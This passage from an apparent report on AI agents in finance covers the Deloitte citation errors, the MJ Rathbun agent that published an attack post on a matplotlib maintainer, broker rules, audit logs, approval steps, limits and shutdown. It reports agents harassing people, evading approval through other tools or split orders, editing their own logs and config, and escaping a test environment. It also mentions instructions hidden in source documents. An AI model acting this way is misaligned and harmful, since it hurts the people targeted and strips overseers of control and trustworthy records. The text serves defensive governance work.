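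The PwC rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence that had no citation of its own, perhaps including sentences the source was never meant to support. The AI checker also counted a fact as unsupported when it was unsure. Other tests found higher citation accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes one in which accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 percent for Claude with search. The results depend so much on the questions and the checking method that a firm needs to measure its own agent on its own reports.

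### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The consultancy Deloitte reviewed an Australian government system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The employment department paid A$440,000 for the work and published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book Rudge had never heard of. He found up to 20 errors, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). They included references to nonexistent academic papers and a made-up quotation from a federal judge.

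This case involved people using AI tools, not an autonomous agent. According to a letter from Deloitte dated 2 September 2025, which Australia's Department of Finance later released, staff used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own AI tool to prepare the report for publication after finishing the review. They had the tools shorten an existing summary of a court case, and complete and format the citations.

Both tasks seem like minor cleanup, which may be why they were dangerous. A tool that can complete a citation can also invent the missing part. A model that shortens a summary doesn't have the original judgment, so it can't check its wording against what the judge wrote. The false quotation may have entered the report this way, though the letter contains no explanation of how it got there.

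The staff's training stressed checking AI output against its sources. According to the letter, their review corrected some errors but missed others. Deloitte did not confirm that AI tools had caused citation errors until a journalist asked about four academic references.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department published a corrected version of the report on 3 October 2025 and replaced it with a further corrected version on 3 February 2026. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22 percent of the fee, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), which attributes the figure to a Senate hearing.

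The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed, which is plausible because the review relied heavily on examining computer code. Rudge objected that the report was in effect an audit of whether the department obeyed the law, so misquoting a judge was more serious than crediting an academic with the wrong book.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, a software agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post, quoted by 404 Media, also accused him of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the change because he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome. The agent could document the rejection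 but had much less basis for its claims about his motives. Shambaugh says the agent's posts also contained obvious factual errors.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their explanation in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set up the agent to fix scientific software, given it its own accounts and told it to blog often. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it went online.

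Nobody can verify this account because the operator is anonymous and the only activity records are on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. His evidence for autonomy includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long, researched posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have written them. The agent probably did publish the post on its own, but the evidence is weaker than complete logs would be.

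The operator's configuration file contained instructions for the agent to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right, along with a rule against being unpleasant and leaking private information. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. A company might give a marketing agent similar instructions to defend its products confidently. Without a check outside the model, nothing would stop that agent from publishing an accusation about a competitor or a critic.

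The technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article about the attack that contained quotations made up by AI. Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, attributes the quotations to a reporter's use of an AI tool, which makes this another case of a person using a model.

### The rules on what firms publish

Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) rules apply to US brokers whether a person or an AI tool writes the text. Brokers also have duties under SEC rules and securities statutes.

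| Publication | Main rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's letter or post to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days | FINRA Rule 2210 | A qualified supervisor generally approves it before use |
| Broker's letter to 25 or fewer retail investors | FINRA Rule 2210 | The firm supervises such letters but needn't approve each one beforehand |
| Research report on shares | FINRA Rule 2241 and SEC Regulation AC | Facts come from reliable information, price targets have a reasonable basis, and the analyst certifies that the views are their own |
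| Company's private message to an analyst or investor | SEC Regulation FD | The company doesn't selectively disclose material nonpublic information |
| Prospectus in a registered share offering | Section 11 of the Securities Act | The company is generally liable for material errors, even without intent |

Rule 2210 also requires communications to be fair and balanced and to give investors a sound basis for judging the facts. It bans false, exaggerated and misleading claims. The Halvern note could break these standards even if nobody at the broker meant to mislead. The limit of 25 investors is hard to apply to agents, which can easily write 500 clients a slightly different letter each. If the letters all make the same claim, a broker would be unwise to treat them as separate letters that need no advance approval.

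Rule 2241 bars investment bankers from approving research before publication, because they may want favourable coverage for their clients. An agent that drafts research while taking instructions from bankers could bring back the influence the rule is meant to remove. Regulation AC requires a named analyst to certify that the report reflects their personal views, which is hard to do honestly if an agent wrote the recommendation and the analyst only skimmed it.

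Regulation FD can apply even when an agent's statement is true. If a company's agent answers an investor's email and mentions this quarter's unannounced sales, the company may have to publish the figure if it is material and the investor hasn't agreed to keep it secret. When the disclosure is unintentional, the company must publish promptly, generally within 24 hours of a senior official learning of it, and it can't meet that deadline if nobody reads what the agent sends.

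A false statement can also be fraud under Rule 10b-5, but the SEC must show that somebody knew it was false or was reckless about it. As with insider trading, carelessness isn't enough. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and over whether to communicate it. A firm that lets an agent publish in its name would struggle to argue that the software company was the maker. Investment advisers face a stricter test for advertisements. They need a reasonable basis for believing they can substantiate each material factual claim if the SEC asks.

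Outside securities law, an attack like the one on Shambaugh could lead to a defamation claim, though an anonymous operator is hard to sue.

### Checking each claim against its source

Claim-by-claim checking starts by splitting a draft into single factual claims and finding the passage cited for each one. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, then has the checker judge separately whether the original citation supports the claim and whether the claim is true on all the evidence available. A source that supports only half of a claim counts as partial support. If the checker can't open a source, it records that there is too little material rather than marking the claim false.

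Checking whether the citation supports the claim separately from whether the claim is true would help with the Halvern note. The March filing supports the $120 million, so the citation passes. The June correction contradicts it, so the claim fails, provided the checker searches for newer filings instead of only reopening the cited one. *CompareDR* also prevents the opposite mistake of accepting an unsupportive citation because the claim is true. Even if additional evidence confirms the claim, the writer has to replace the citation.

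An agent's calculations have to be checked separately, because the results don't appear in any source. Ordinary software can recalculate Halvern's share value from the stated inputs. It could also have checked the claim about Netflix's share prices by multiplying the quantities by the prices, but only if somebody had recognised that the claim involved arithmetic.

An AI model can do much of the reading, but it makes errors of its own. It should work from the source documents rather than the writing agent's notes, or it will confirm the agent's mistakes. The documents may also contain hidden instructions. *CompareDR* tells its checker to ignore any instructions in the sources, but telling a model to do this is no more reliable here than in email.

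Suppose a draft contains five unsupported claims and the checker has a 90% chance of catching each one. If its misses are independent, about 40% of such drafts will go out with at least one of those claims. A firm can reduce this risk by having a person check every claim that affects a recommendation, a price or somebody's reputation. Checking all the claims in a report by hand takes about two hours if there are around 25 and each takes five minutes. That is practical for a research note, but probably not for hundreds of client letters.

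None of these checks would stop a true but confidential claim. To stop one, the firm has to record which document each claim came from and compare that document's restrictions with the list of recipients. The firm could look up the restrictions in the inventory that Michael and colleagues recommend for deal data.

### What human sign-off adds

Anthropic says its finance agents keep users "firmly in the loop", with users approving work before it goes to a client or a regulator. Requiring approval would probably have stopped the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent published it without anyone reading it first. A company can enforce this as it would for email, by letting the agent save drafts but not publish them.

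Sign-off helped Deloitte much less, because people already controlled the release and had reviewed the AI tools' output. The references needed a complete check, which a signature doesn't provide. Reviewers also tend to read less carefully the more approvals they handle, and a fluent report with working links gives them little reason to slow down.

A reviewer can check a draft more effectively if each claim appears next to the exact passage that supports it, along with the source's date and any later correction. The software should list unsupported claims at the top and block the draft's release until the reviewer removes them or finds evidence. The Halvern analyst would then have seen the June correction beside the $120 million figure without having to think of looking for it.

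## Recording and reviewing what an agent did

The analyst who checked the Halvern note could open the filing it cited, but an order to buy shares has no citations. To find out later why Marsh's agent bought 10,000 Corran shares three days before the merger announcement, a reviewer would need an audit log, a time-stamped record of what the agent read, which tools it called and who approved the action.

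### What the log must hold

Suppose the SEC writes to Marsh's firm a month after the announcement to ask who or what chose the shares and what they had seen. The table uses the version of the case in which the agent found the merger agreement itself. The times are invented.

| Field | Entry for the Corran order | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Marsh's agent and its model version | Whether the agent or Marsh placed the order |
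| User | Helen Marsh | Whose permissions the agent was using |
| Instruction | Her request for better returns, and the standing ban on insider trading | Whether she asked for Corran shares |
| Documents retrieved | A colleague's email at 10:02, an excerpt from the merger agreement at 10:04 | Whether the merger terms reached the model |
| Tool calls | Searches for "Corran" in the mailbox and deal room, then an order at 10:06 | Whether the agent went looking for the deal or came across it |
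| Approval | None, because the order was under $250,000 | Whether Marsh saw the order before it went out |
| Result | 10,000 shares bought at $22 | Whether the order went through once, twice or not at all |
| Time | One clock for every entry | Whether the agent read the excerpt before it bought |

Without the list of documents the agent retrieved, the SEC can show that the purchase was well timed but has little to connect it to the merger. An innocent firm needs the list just as much, because if the agent had worked only from Corran's published accounts, a complete record of what it retrieved would be the firm's best evidence of that.

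A missing instruction could protect or harm Marsh, because the table might show the same searches and order even if she had typed "buy more Corran before Thursday".

The time field is hard to get right because the entries come from different companies' systems, whose clocks may disagree. If the deal room's clock runs three minutes slow, the agent opened the excerpt at 10:07, not at the recorded time of 10:04. It had placed the order a minute earlier, so the merger agreement can't have been the reason for the trade.

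A file name is also a poor record of what the agent read, because the search returned an excerpt and a later draft of the agreement may give a different price. Saving the excerpt in the log solves this, but the log then contains inside information, so an engineer who opens it to fix a fault learns about the merger. The firm could instead save a digital fingerprint of the excerpt, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. But the firm needs a copy of the text to compare with the fingerprint, and the confidentiality agreement may require it to destroy its copies. Many such agreements allow one copy for compliance purposes, and a firm that uses agents has a new reason to ask for that exception.

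If the lending agent passed on the news through the partners' notes, the portfolio agent's log would list only those notes. A reviewer would have to trace the line "positive on Corran this week" back to the lending agent's session, and from there to the deal room. This is practical if every note includes the ID of the session that produced it. Otherwise, the reviewer may not be able to trace the line past the notes.

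Agents may also save the model's reasoning, but a model's written reasons are not a dependable record of why it acted, as the false reports in Onyame and colleagues' 2026 tests showed.

A better test is to rerun the same model many times on the saved inputs, with and without the merger excerpt. If it bought Corran in 80 of 100 runs with the excerpt and in 3 of 100 without it, the excerpt very probably influenced the decision to buy. That would be useful evidence in a court that requires proof that a trader used the information, though no court has yet had to decide what such a test proves about a person. The test is possible only if the firm kept the full inputs and the AI company still offers that version of the model.

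### What current products record

No single company is likely to hold all eight fields for the Corran trade. The log from Intralinks' connector covers the visit to the deal room but not the order. A broker such as Robinhood has the order but presumably not the conversation that led to it. The firm has to combine these records itself, preferably before anyone asks for them.

Microsoft divides the work among several products. In Microsoft's guidance, Entra supplies the agent's identity, and the data protection service Purview supplies the labels and information barriers that apply when an agent opens or shares a file. Agent 365 adds monitoring. When Microsoft launched Agent 365, it also announced a preview planned for June 2026 in which its security software, Defender, would map each agent's devices, MCP servers and identities, and the cloud resources those identities can reach.

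For managed agents, Anthropic promises a log in its Claude Console where compliance and engineering staff can inspect "every tool call and decision".

| Product | What it contributes | What a reviewer of the Corran trade would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Entra | The agent's identity and the access rules that applied to it | What the agent did with its access |
| Purview | Labels, data loss prevention rules and information barriers | The order and its result |
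| Agent 365 | An inventory of agents and monitoring of their activity | A full account from inside another company's agent |
| Defender (preview announced for June 2026) | A map of what each agent can reach, with file and network activity | Marsh's instruction and any approval |
| Anthropic's log for managed agents | Tool calls and decisions | Events outside that agent, such as the lending agent's session |

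Defender's map might have been more useful before the trade than after it. It could show a security team that one identity reached both confidential files and a server for placing orders, the combination that made the trade possible.

Microsoft states that it "doesn't enforce runtime behavior for non-Microsoft agents", so if Marsh's agent came from another company, Microsoft's software would not control which shares it chose. The preview planned for June was also to let Defender block running coding agents that behave maliciously, such as by trying to send sensitive data out. An ordinary-looking share purchase probably wouldn't trigger a block.

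Agent 365 can import lists of agents from Amazon's and Google's cloud services, a feature that was in preview in May. This helps a bank find agents it had forgotten about, but even a complete list doesn't show what the agents did, so the bank also needs logs.

In the analyst's report *Agent 365* (2025, updated June 2026), Miller describes the product as a collection of loosely coupled features rather than a single service. He warns that documentation is limited and that many agents need some modification to work with it. A bank with agents from several suppliers should therefore expect gaps in coverage.

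Anthropic's launch announcement includes no similar promise for finance templates that run on an analyst's desktop. It also doesn't list the log's fields, so "every tool call" could mean the full text the agent retrieved or only the name of the search. Reviewers would need the full text to reconstruct what information the model had.

A firm can test its logs with a simple exercise. One employee has an agent read a few harmless documents and then place a practice order. A colleague who wasn't there tries to reconstruct the order from the logs and notes anything they have to guess, since those details are missing from the record.

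### Matching documents, lists and orders

Logs help investigators examine a trade they already suspect. To find suspicious trades, a firm can link its document access records to its restricted list and to trade surveillance, which screens orders and trades for signs of insider dealing or manipulation.

Suppose Marsh's compliance department is slow and adds Corran to the restricted list a day after the agent buys the shares.

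| Record | Entry | How it looks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Document access | Monday, 10:04: the agent opens the merger agreement | A lender is reviewing its papers |
| Trade surveillance | Monday, 10:06: the fund buys 10,000 Corran shares | A fund is adding to a holding |
| Restricted list | Tuesday, 9:00: compliance adds Corran | The firm has a new deal |

Each entry is routine, and the order is suspicious only when someone sees all three together. Software could do the matching in five steps:

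1. It tags every deal room and folder with the companies concerned. Banks often give deals code names, so compliance has to supply the link between, say, "Project Heron" and Corran.
2. For each order, it looks up the company that issued the shares.
3. It searches the past 30 days for restricted documents about that company opened by the agent, by the agent's user, or by another agent whose notes it read.
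4. It checks whether the company is on the restricted list, and checks past orders again whenever the list changes.
5. If everything matches, it sends a reviewer the order together with the documents.

The fourth step matters here because a check on Monday alone would have found nothing. The third step has to include Marsh herself, since she knew about the merger whether or not her agent had any information about it.

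The search also has to cover more than one order at a time, because an agent could buy the same 10,000 shares in twenty small orders over a week. On market manipulation, FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) criticises brokers whose reviews ignore patterns over several days or across different customers. A search with the same weakness would miss a slow accumulation of Corran shares.

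The match fails when the agent infers the merger from small items such as Marsh's calendar, the compliance email and the postponed investor meeting. None of these is a deal document, so the first step gives the software nothing to match. The firm could widen the search to every email that mentions a company, but the software would then flag orders in any company that anyone had written about. To recognise that the items pointed to a merger, the software would have to weigh them together, much as the agent did.

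Comparing company names in the records would also miss trades in other companies. The names would not match if the agent had bought shares in one of Corran's rivals, as Panuwat did with a company similar to his employer.

A firm can catch some of these trades by working backwards from takeover announcements. After each one, a reviewer pulls every order that agents placed in the target's shares over the previous month and reads everything those agents had retrieved. The reviewer would then see the calendar entries and the email together. Including orders in the target's closest competitors would cover trades like Panuwat's. This review comes too late to prevent the trade, but there are few orders to check, and the reviewer already knows which secret to look for.

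### Rare events and false alerts

Firms can't simply run a detector over everything their agents do, because improper actions are rare.

Suppose a bank's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, counting every search, draft and order, and 10 of them are improper. A detector catches 90 percent of the improper actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the proper ones.

- It flags 9 of the 10 improper actions and misses one.
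- It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,990 actions, or about 1,000.

If a bank receives about 1,009 alerts about its agents' actions, and only nine of those actions are improper, checking each alert for ten minutes would take 21 people a full eight-hour day. After a hundred false alarms in a row, those people may well start closing alerts without reading them.

| Change to the system | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that is real |
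|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The detector catches all 10 | 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| It wrongly flags only 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| It checks only the 10,000 orders, which include all 10 improper actions | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

Catching every improper action barely helps, because almost all the work comes from false alerts. The biggest improvement comes from searching a smaller set in which improper actions are more common, which the bank can do by matching orders with restricted documents. However, the last row assumes every improper action is an order. A detector that looks only at orders will miss an agent emailing a client's secret to a rival bidder, so the bank needs a separate narrow search for that.

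A bank can also cut false alerts by raising the detector's threshold, but it will then miss more real cases. FINRA found that some brokers set thresholds too low or too high to identify meaningful activity, and others never checked whether their thresholds still suited their business. It also found firms that reviewed alerts late, assigned too few people to the work or did not record the reviewers' conclusions. These findings come from conventional surveillance for market manipulation. Agents are likely to make the staffing problem worse because they let one employee start far more activity.

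Brokers are beginning to explore surveillance agents that monitor alerts or trading for insider dealing and manipulation, according to Ruppert in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. Such an agent could gather the documents for each of the 1,009 alerts and put the most serious alerts first. If it can also close alerts, it might close one of the nine real ones, so the bank needs to log the agent's work and have a person check a sample of the alerts it closed.

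FINRA has used machine learning for market surveillance for about a decade, its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. Its data covers many brokers, so it may notice a cluster of purchases before a takeover when no single firm could. It would still have to ask each firm what its agents had read.

### What US firms have to keep

US rules on records predate agents and mostly concern communications and orders. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications about their business, including internal ones, and any approvals of them for at least three years. Brokers can store these records in a form that nobody can alter or, under amendments the SEC adopted in 2022, in a system that preserves every change and deletion.

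Marsh's firm is probably an investment adviser, so Rule 204-2 applies instead. It generally requires firms to keep records for five years, and it covers a narrower set of written communications, including those about investment advice and placing orders. For each order, the adviser must also record who recommended it and who placed it. The rule is written as if both are people. Marsh's firm could reasonably enter her name to show who is responsible, but a later reader would think she had picked the shares unless the record also showed that an agent did.

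The rules clearly cover an email that an agent sends to a client. They are less clear about the text an agent produces on the way there:

| Text | Do the rules probably require the firm to keep it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's email to a client about an investment | Yes |
| Marsh's request for better returns, which led to an order | Probably |
| The lending agent's summary in the partners' notes | Probably for a broker, since colleagues read it as an internal communication |
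| Search queries and results inside the agent's session | Unclear |

Neither the SEC nor FINRA had set retention rules specifically for AI by August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). A panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers told PYMNTS's readers, through that report, that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. The technology firm Red Oak assembled the panel, and suppliers of compliance software benefit when firms keep more records. Still, an investigator of the Corran trade would most want to see the material in the last row of the table, so a firm that keeps only what the rules clearly require could comply and be unable to explain its own trade.

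Keeping full logs also creates risks. The logs contain clients' secrets, a court can order the firm to hand them over, and a thief who steals them gets the contents of many deal rooms at once. It makes sense to keep full logs for agents that can trade or write to outsiders, and shorter ones for agents that only manage calendars.

FINRA Rule 3110 also requires brokers to review correspondence and internal communications, and to record who reviewed what, when, and what the firm did about any serious problem. Just opening a message does not count as a review. An employee's click on "Approve All" would be weak evidence of one.

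The same rule requires brokers to look for possible insider trades in the firm's own accounts and those of its staff, and to investigate them promptly. If staff misuse AI, the firm has to establish the root cause, how far the misconduct went and whether it harmed customers, according to National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons*. Reconstructing the events is quick with complete logs and may be impossible without them.

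Logs from approved tools don't cover what employees do in personal ChatGPT or Claude accounts. If Marsh pasted the lending papers into one, her firm would have no record of it. Since 2021 the SEC has fined dozens of firms whose staff discussed business in messaging apps that the firms did not archive. Firms don't archive conversations in personal AI accounts either, and those conversations may include recommendations to trade.

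On 9 July 2026, FINRA proposed dropping the general requirement that a supervisor approve each retail communication before use (Mondaq, *FINRA Seeks To Modernize Rule 2210*). Each broker would decide, based on risk, which communications need approval, though retail research reports always would. For the rest, it would have to train its staff, monitor what they send and keep evidence of both. The proposal would make it much easier to use an agent that writes 500 slightly different client letters, but the firm would depend more on its logs to show that it had supervised them. The comment period ended on 11 September.

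### What FINRA and the SEC say about agents

FINRA's 2026 report, published in December 2025, contains a new section on generative AI with a page on agents. It names seven areas of risk, several of which the Corran trade would illustrate:

- **Autonomy:** an agent acts without a person's approval.
- **Scope and authority:** it goes beyond what the user intended or allowed.
- **Auditability:** the many steps in its work make the outcome hard to trace or explain.
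- **Data sensitivity:** it stores, discloses or misuses confidential information.
- **Domain knowledge:** a general-purpose agent lacks the expertise for a specialised task.
- **Rewards:** a badly designed goal leads it to decisions that hurt investors, firms or markets.
- **General AI risks:** bias, invented facts and loss of privacy still apply.

The report suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access and data handling, where to involve a person, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict its behaviour. For generative AI in general, it suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check outputs regularly. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes this as significantly more specific than what FINRA wrote a year earlier.

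FINRA phrases all of this as something firms "may" do. Its binding requirement is the older Rule 3110, under which a firm must have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. But a broker that let an agent trade without keeping prompts or outputs would now have to explain why it ignored a practice FINRA had described in print.

Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, followed up in January 2026 with the list that includes surveillance agents. It also includes trade execution agents, which analyse the market, devise strategies and carry out transactions "with varying levels of human oversight". FINRA based the list on conversations with many brokers, so some are at least interested in letting agents trade. Ruppert does not report how many let agents trade, or whether any agent trades without approval. He says the document creates no new requirements.

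The SEC's examination priorities for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026 include firms' policies for monitoring AI in trading, fraud detection, back-office work and some areas of compliance, according to National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine*. The SEC now calls the technology "super intelligence", which makes the priorities document harder to search, but National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* notes that the legal standards have not changed.

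Examiners also plan to compare firms' controls with what the firms have told investors. A fund that advertises constant human monitoring of its trading agents but whose staff read only one alert in ten would have a problem even if no agent had made an improper trade. The priorities are not rules, but examiners can cite a firm for breaking existing rules, and a citation can lead to an enforcement case.

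## Human approval, limits and shutdown

The firm could use a complete log to find out why Marsh's agent bought Corran shares, but by then the fund would already own them. To prevent the purchase, the firm would have needed to require human approval for the order or set a limit that blocked it. If both safeguards fail, someone has to stop the agent and deal with what it has already done.

### How an approval step works

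An approval step works best in a program between the agent and the system that carries out its requests. When the agent requests a share purchase, this program holds the order and checks it against the firm's triggers for human approval. If a trigger applies, the program sends the order to an approver and releases it only if she agrees.

The simplest rule is to require human approval above a set amount, which was $250,000 for Marsh's agent. A firm can also require approval for certain types of action, for new payees, or after the agent has read certain documents. The Corran order cost only $220,000, so it didn't need approval, although the agent had opened a merger agreement two minutes earlier. It would have needed approval under a rule covering every order placed after the agent has visited a deal room.

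The firm also has to choose the right approver. Marsh knew about the merger, but a portfolio manager at a large bank might not, and would then see an ordinary purchase and probably approve it. Showing him the excerpt the agent had read would solve that problem but give him inside information. Such requests should go to a compliance officer who is allowed to see both the deal and the trade.

For an ordinary order, the approver needs to see the security, the price, the amount, the total the agent has committed that day and the documents it used. The agent's summary of its reasons is a poor substitute for the documents. The program also has to lock the order's details so that the agent can't change an approved 1,000 shares to 10,000 before the order goes out. Approval should expire after a few minutes because the price may have moved.

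These controls fail if the agent can act by another path. An agent that needs approval to use the order tool might email the fund's broker with an instruction to buy, run code that uses a saved password, or pass the job to another agent. It might also split a $300,000 order into three orders of $100,000. This can happen even if the model has no goal of evading its controls, because after a refusal it may simply try the next tool that could complete the task.

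The firm can block most of these ways around approval by giving the trading credentials only to the approval program and by comparing the total of an agent's orders with the threshold. It can test these controls by telling an agent to buy a practice security without approval and watching what it tries.

### How often people approve without checking

The best-known figures on human approval from 2026 come from programming. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

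People who approve 93 percent of requests may still be checking each one, since a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 95 percent if 95 percent were proper. To measure carelessness, a researcher would need to know which requests were improper and count how many of them the reviewers approved.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. This approach can be sensible for code, because a programmer can usually restore the old version and tests will catch some of the mistakes. It is poorly suited to share orders and payments, which may be complete before anyone can interrupt.

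Approvers may also take more care in finance. An approver at a bank may have a legal duty to review the action, and her name goes into a record that an examiner can read. But if she receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day, she has only 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. Checking a payment against the invoice and the supplier's usual bank details takes longer than that, so she will have to skip some checks however conscientious she is.

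A bank can measure how often its own approvers miss improper requests instead of relying on a figure for programmers. It could plant 50 improper requests among the real ones over three months, with a block that stops them from taking effect. If the approvers let 10 through, the miss rate is 20 percent, although with only 50 tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 33 percent. Even that rough estimate would be enough for the bank to judge whether it relies too heavily on human approval.

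The obvious remedy is to send people fewer requests, but then something else has to handle the rest. Some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses and oversees other AI systems, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. A checking model doesn't get tired, but a misleading document could fool both it and the model it checks, particularly if they come from the same developer. It makes more sense to have the checking model rank requests for human review than to let it approve large payments.

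### Limits that work without an approver

A limit stops an action even if nobody is watching. Suppose a faulty agent places six orders a minute, each for $50,000. In ten minutes it commits $3 million. A limit of $100,000 per order stops none of these orders. With a daily cap of $500,000, the broker's software accepts the first ten orders, which take less than two minutes, and refuses any more that day.

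| Limit | Example | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $500,000 a day | Ten bad orders in under two minutes |
| Rate | One order a minute | $3 million in an hour, if there is no cap |
| Running time | The session ends after 30 minutes | 180 orders, or $9 million, at six a minute |
| Data | No access to deal rooms for an agent that trades | Trades based on the partners' shared notes |
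| Counterparties | Payments only to approved suppliers | A false invoice from an approved supplier |

The limits work better together. With both the cap and the limit of one order a minute, the agent takes about ten minutes to use up its $500,000, which gives someone a chance to see the alert and stop it after two or three orders.

How much a cap protects a firm depends on which agents and orders it covers and when it resets. If five agents each have a cap of $500,000, together they can commit $2.5 million, so the firm also needs a cap for all of them combined. If the cap resets at midnight, an agent can commit $500,000 just before and another $500,000 just after. The cap should include open orders as well as completed ones, or an agent can exceed it by sending many orders before the first one is completed.

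A cap can also do harm, because an agent that has used up its allowance can't sell a falling share. Exempting all sales would avoid this problem but create another risk. Repeated sales caused the largest loss in Yan and colleagues' experiment, where an agent had false information about its holdings. A safer exemption would allow the agent to sell only what the broker's own records show the fund owns.

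An agent that works for days accumulates text in its memory, including mistaken assumptions and perhaps an instruction that a stranger hid in an email. Limiting its running time and starting each session afresh removes these, unless the agent saves them in its notes and reads them back. Short sessions also allow credentials that expire quickly, which are less useful to a thief.

Of these limits, only the one on data could have prevented the Corran trade, which was a single order of ordinary size.

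### What shutdown requires

Ending the agent's process stops the model from producing further requests. It doesn't cancel an order that is waiting at a broker, a payment due tomorrow or the work of another agent that the first one has started. A firm that wants to stop Marsh's agent at 10:30 on a busy morning would have to do several things, roughly in this order:

1. **Block new actions.** The approval program or the broker refuses all the agent's requests. This comes first because it takes effect immediately.
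2. **Revoke credentials.** Administrators withdraw the agent's tokens, passwords and keys. Some services accept a token until it expires, even after an administrator has withdrawn the permission behind it, so the block in the first step has to stay in place.
3. **Stop the processes.** These include subagents, scheduled tasks and copies on other servers. The firm saves the logs and the agent's memory before anything deletes them.
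4. **Cancel open orders and pending payments.** A cancellation can arrive too late, so the firm waits for the broker or bank to confirm each one.
5. **Find completed actions.** Staff compare the records of the broker, the bank and the mail system with the agent's log, and don't rely on the agent's own report.
6. **Keep the service running.** People or simpler software take over the work that can't wait.

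The second step is harder when agents share credentials. Revoking an Entra blueprint's credentials may stop every agent made from it, including some that the firm needs.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cost money. An agent might buy $1 million of shares and then sell futures to protect the fund against a fall in the market. If the firm stops it between the two trades, the fund holds the shares without the protection. Someone who understands the strategy then has to decide quickly whether to complete the second trade or reverse the first.

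The sixth step is easy to neglect while the agent is working well. If an agent has matched a bank's payments for two years, the staff who used to do it may have left or forgotten how. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, counts the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI. A bank can check whether its staff can still do the work by switching the agent off for a morning each quarter and having them do it.

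EU rules in force since 2018 require investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU. These rules apply to an AI agent if its trading counts as algorithmic, which it probably does when software decides the price, timing or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. But they only cover orders, so they don't help with an email the agent has sent or a document it has copied.

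### The measures at US banks

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Reuters reported on 23 November, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that US banks had since tightened controls on their own agents through separation, restricted credentials, shorter running times and protected records.

Running agents in separate environments limits how far a fault can spread. If a bank separates its payments agent from its research agent, an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically gain access to the other. The separation has to cover shared notes as well as servers, or information can still pass between the agents, as it did in the Corran case.

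Restricted credentials and shorter running times limit what a misbehaving agent can do and for how long. An agent that can edit its own log could delete the entry for a bad order, perhaps only while cleaning up after an error. A bank can prevent this by having another system write the log to storage that the agent can't change.

All four measures make sense against an agent that breaks out of its environment, but they are less suited to one that stays within its permissions and buys the wrong shares.

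### The FSB's practices

The FSB published a draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026 and the final report on 15 October. The 12 practices are voluntary and cover all types of financial institution, including banks, insurers and fund managers (FSB, 2026).

Four of them concern the whole organisation. The board and senior management align the use of AI with the firm's strategy and the amount of risk it accepts. The firm assigns clear responsibilities and includes AI in its existing risk management, with records of where AI is used. It updates these arrangements as the technology changes.

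The other eight cover a single AI system from first proposal to retirement. DIGIT lists them, and the right-hand column below shows how each applies to an agent that can place orders.

| Practice | What it could mean for a trading agent |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The firm judges what the agent could do at worst, before it starts and again later |
| Technology selection | A fixed program does the job if the task doesn't need a language model |
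| Data governance | The agent's prices and holdings are accurate and up to date |
| Explainability and transparency | The firm adds other controls where it can't explain why the agent chose a trade |
| Performance management | Staff keep testing the agent after launch |
| Human oversight | A person approves the riskier orders |
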